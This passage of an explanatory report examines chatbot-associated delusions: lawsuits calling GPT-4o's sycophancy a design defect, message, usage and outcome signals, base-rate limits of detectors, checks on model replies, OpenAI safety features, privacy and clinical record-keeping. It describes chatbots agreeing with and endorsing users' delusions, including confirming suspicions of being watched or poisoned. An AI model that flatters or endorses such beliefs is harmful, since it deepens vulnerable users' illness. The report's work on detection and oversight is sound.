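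Sycophancy is especially hard to classify in law. It comes from how a company trains its model, which sounds like design, but it reaches the user only as words. In November 2025, seven suits filed against OpenAI in California, some of them over delusions, alleged that GPT-4o's sycophancy was a design defect. If courts accept that argument, companies will have a strong financial reason to change how their models respond. If courts treat every reply as protected speech, people could sue over a missing time limit but not over a chatbot's agreement with their delusions, even if the agreement caused most of the harm.

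## What should developers and clinicians monitor?

Developers can see what users and chatbots write but rarely learn what happens to users afterwards. Clinicians see the illness but often don't see the conversations. Regulators could force companies to act, but *An Echo Chamber of One* points out that regulators have little information to act on.

### Messages, usage and outcomes

| Signal | Examples | What it can detect | What it misses |
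|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | The user's delusional statements, the assistant's endorsement of them | Content effects | Harm from lost sleep or isolation when the messages look harmless |
| Usage | Session length, night-time use, rising frequency, return to one topic | Medium effects | A short exchange that endorses a dangerous belief |
| Outcomes | Sleep, work, relationships, contact with clinicians | Deterioration from any cause, including illnesses in which the chatbot is only the theme | The cause of the deterioration |

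Message filters and time limits can each miss problems that the other could catch. If a man plans a novel with a chatbot until five every morning, a message filter would let the conversation through because none of the messages is delusional, even though he is barely sleeping. A time limit would not catch a four-minute conversation at lunchtime in which a woman asks whether her sister is poisoning her and the chatbot agrees.

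A user's delusional statements can reveal that someone is ill even if the chatbot did nothing to cause it. Only the chatbot's replies can show an effect from what it said, so a company should count users' statements and the chatbot's separately.

A change in chatbot use is more informative than a high level of use. A nurse on night shifts may have used a chatbot at three in the morning for a year without any problem, but someone who started doing so last week may have stopped sleeping. Even then, the change could be an early sign of illness rather than its cause. Returning repeatedly to one topic is also ambiguous, since doctoral students do this too.

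Outcomes matter most to the patient, but they appear late and companies rarely see them. If the man loses his job and the woman stops eating with her family, both need help, whatever part the chatbot played.

### Why most flagged users would not be ill

Suppose a company wants to detect users who are psychotic or manic. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of either can serve as the true share for this example. The company's detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of affected users, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly passes 99% of everyone else. For a million users, the results would be:

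| | Affected | Not affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 630 | 9,993 | 10,623 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 989,307 | 989,377 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

Only 630 of the 10,623 flagged users, about 6%, are true cases. The detector wrongly flags just 1% of unaffected users, but there are so many unaffected users that they make up most of those flagged. For half of the flags to be right, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.94%.

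An automatic response must therefore do little harm to a healthy person. A more careful reply or a link to a helpline would qualify, but locking accounts or alerting relatives would wrongly target about 16 healthy people for every true case. Human review would help, but a service with 800 million weekly users would produce about 8.5 million flags a week. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take nearly 18,000 full-time staff.

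Combining signals would reduce false alarms. If the company ran the detector only on users whose night-time use had recently risen sharply, and 1% of those users were affected, about 48% of the flags would be right. However, the detector would miss every affected user who kept normal hours.

The 6% is probably too high for AI-associated delusions. If chatbots had contributed to the illness of only a tenth of the affected users, and the detector picked out those users equally well, about 0.6% of flags would be right. Real detectors may also be less accurate. Of the Reddit posts flagged by the detector in *AI Psychosis*, 94% came from delusion-related forums, but the researchers had collected equal numbers of delusion-related and other posts. The reported scores imply that it wrongly flagged between 2% and 6% of the other posts. If only one post in 1,000 were delusion-related, only 1.5% to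 4% of its flags would be right.

Automatic labels need checking, even in the logs of people with known delusions. Moore and colleagues reviewed every message that their model had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 labelled as suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 labelled as violent. They had particular trouble getting the model to distinguish role play from sincere statements, and they warn against relying too heavily on any percentage from such tools.

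### Monitoring the chatbot instead of the user

A company can check whether its model's replies endorse delusions without diagnosing any users. A false alarm then means that someone examines an acceptable reply, not that a healthy user is labelled psychotic. The replies may also be slightly easier to classify than users' messages. When Mehta and colleagues used a language model to label delusional messages, human raters agreed with 75% of its positive labels for chatbot messages and 67% for user messages.

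Monitoring replies also makes better use of an imperfect detector, because the company mainly needs to know the overall rate. Suppose a detector with the same 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity checks a million replies before a model update and a million after it, and the share endorsing a delusion rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. The number of flags would rise from 10,890 to 11,780. Most of the flags would still be wrong, but chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 300, so the company would know that something had changed. However, if the new model wrote in a style that confused the detector, the false alarm rate could rise from 1% to 1.09% and produce nearly the same increase. People would therefore need to check random samples of replies from before and after the update.

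OpenAI already estimates how often ChatGPT's replies to real users break its rules on mental health. It also asks clinicians to rate replies, who agree with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. So people disagree about whether a model is safe partly because they disagree about what a good reply would be.

Companies can also test a model without reading anyone's conversations. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) simulates users with various conditions, including psychosis. One trusts almost nobody except the AI, another has started to see paranoid experiences as a special gift, a third dismisses the feeling of being watched as a harmless quirk, and a fourth is thinking of confronting the people he suspects. Like checks on real replies, these tests would not detect a problem with the man who plans his novel all night.

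### Systems in use and on trial

OpenAI's newer systems mostly deal with suicide and violence. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about warning signs in a user's earlier chats. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In internal tests spanning several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's performance on safe replies improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

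Such notes might be useful for delusions, which often develop over many chats, but OpenAI has not announced a version for them. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and mistakes would matter more with delusions. A note that wrongly described a novelist's plot as her own belief could affect her later conversations.

Other systems alert people the user knows. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that parents who use the company's parental controls receive safety notifications about their teenagers. In May 2026 the company added Trusted Contact, an optional feature that lets adults name someone for ChatGPT to notify. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that people in crisis may find it hard to set up. The feature is for people at risk of suicide, and someone with a grandiose delusion may never feel they need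 it.

Researchers can't use any of these systems to find out what happened to the user. A project by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford is meant to fill this gap by comparing patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. In January, UCSF (2026) expected the study to start later in the year. López González explains in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that the researchers want to know whether heavy chatbot use is a symptom of psychosis, a cause of it, or something that makes an existing illness worse. Sarma, one of the researchers, also hopes to find markers in the logs that predict a crisis, which companies could use to restrict access or alert a child's parents.

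Linking the records would let researchers compare the date when a belief first appears in a log with the dates of the first recorded symptoms and of any change in medication. But a study of only patients can't show how many people have similar conversations and stay well. Also, a marker that works in a clinic may fail elsewhere. If 10% of patients were in crisis, the detector from the earlier example would be correct for 91% of the patients it flagged, compared with 6% of the ordinary users it flagged.

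A project at South London and Maudsley, a British mental health trust, will search anonymised records for mentions of chatbots and review some of the patients with psychosis. Like the Vanderbilt and Danish searches, it will be limited by what clinicians chose to write down.

### Privacy and the fear of being watched

If staff reviewed every flag in the earlier example, they would read the conversations of about 8 million unaffected people a week. Some of those conversations would be about marriages, illnesses or crimes, and users who knew about the reviews might stop confiding in the chatbot or switch to one with no monitoring. *An Echo Chamber of One* suggests that secure logs could work like an aircraft's flight recorder, which investigators open only after an accident, but accepts that privacy is a serious objection. Counting flagged replies for each model version would reveal much less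 about individuals, especially if the company did not keep the conversations.

For some users, visible monitoring could itself feed a delusion. The most common technology delusion in the Los Angeles records was that someone had hacked the patient's devices, and 3 of Moore and colleagues' 19 users felt watched. Augustin and colleagues mention reports of chatbots confirming users' suspicions that someone was monitoring them. Users who are fond of a chatbot can have such fears too. PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion* says that Ms. A, who had named ChatGPT "Alfred", came to believe it was taking control of her phone.

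A man who believes that a company is reading his thoughts could take the message "our system has detected signs of illness" as proof. He would be partly right, since software is reading what he types. Hiding the monitoring would be worse, because he might read about it in the news, and an assistant that denied it would be lying. Companies could tell all users in advance what the software looks for and who can see the results. The assistant could then respond to what he has written ("You said you haven't slept since Tuesday") and not mention a detection system unless he asks.

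Alerts to relatives carry a similar risk. If a woman thinks her sister is plotting against her, a message from ChatGPT to the sister will look like part of the plot. It would be safer to agree on such alerts while the patient is well. Shah and Morrin suggest discussing with patients a "digital safety care plan" that restricts chatbot access during acute psychosis. The same plan could list who may receive an alert.

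### What clinicians should ask

*How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use* describes how Torous's team asked more than 100 mental health clinicians to respond to an invented case. A man with obsessive-compulsive disorder had left a helpful support group and was spending several hours a night with a chatbot that "understands me better than anyone". Most clinicians were curious, but many did not explore how much he used it or in what pattern. Torous recommends asking about both, and also which chatbot the man uses, what he talks about with it, what he gets from it and what it replaces.

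*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) offers a longer interview guide. It covers how and why patients use AI, how attached they are to it, whether it has affected their beliefs or safety, and how it affects their sleep, work and relationships. The guide is a teaching aid, not a validated screening test. Its suggested questions do not include whether heavy use came before the symptoms or who first raised the belief, both of which would help to distinguish the explanations.

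| Question | What the answer can suggest | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| When did use begin and become heavy, compared with the first symptoms? | If heavy use came later, it did not start the illness | Early symptoms are easy to miss |
| Who first raised the belief, and how did the other respond? | A chatbot that introduced or endorsed it may have had a content effect | The patient may have held the belief before typing it |
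| How many hours did the patient use the chatbot and sleep, and at what times? | Long nights with harmless replies point to a medium effect | Something else may have kept the patient awake |
| What happened when use stopped? | Improvement suggests that the chatbot was sustaining the delusion, while no change fits a theme | Treatment often starts at the same time |

Transcripts can help with the first three questions. Augustin and colleagues describe them as a detailed record of how beliefs developed. They also advise asking whether the patient has told the chatbot things that nobody else knows. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that some patients mention using a chatbot but not what they told it. With the patient's consent, a clinician could search the transcript for the first mention of the belief and read the messages around it, rather than reading several thousand from the start.

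Clinicians should ask the same questions of patients whose delusions have nothing to do with AI. If they ask only when a patient mentions a chatbot, they won't learn how often heavy chatbot use precedes delusions about other things.

### A record that others can compare

A note that says only "uses ChatGPT" is of little use, as Hudon and colleagues point out. Their model entry gives the daily hours, the purpose and the effects on the patient's beliefs and daily life, which is enough for ordinary care. Comparing cases across hospitals and companies would take more, and the following would be a reasonable minimum:

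- The dates of first use, of heavy use and of the first symptoms, and whether each date comes from a log, the patient or a relative.
- The product and model version, and whether memory or voice was on.
- Daily hours of use, use between midnight and six, and hours of sleep, for the four weeks before the first symptoms and the four weeks before treatment.
- Who first stated the belief, and whether the chatbot endorsed it, questioned it or did neither.
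- How certain the patient was, from 0 to 100, at the first assessment and at each follow-up.
- Diagnosis, earlier episodes, drug use, changes in medication and recent losses or stress.
- Whether use stopped or fell, what happened to the belief, and what else changed at the same time.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), the Vanderbilt study, shows why these details matter. The team could identify the product as ChatGPT in 15 of the 28 linked cases, and they had to use GPT-4o's release date as a rough guide to the model. Their raters agreed on the chatbot's role 83% of the time. The researchers want prospective studies that include chat logs. Hospitals that adopt a shared record should have two people code some of the same cases, so that others can see how much the answers depend on the rater.

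Calculating rates would also require hospitals to report how many patients they asked, and companies to publish the number of users and hours of use for each model version. *An Echo Chamber of One* proposes case registries and an extension of the Yellow Card scheme, through which people in Britain report suspected side effects of medicines. Such reports could reveal a new problem quickly, but their number would also rise whenever newspapers covered the subject. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised data on harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers. Borderline cases would be particularly useful because they could include people who had similar conversations but did not become ill.

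Hospitals and companies could exchange completed records instead of whole conversations. A patient could export the chat log, and the hospital could fill in the record from it. A rare belief combined with exact dates could still identify someone, so the shared version should give broad categories of belief and the number of days between events.
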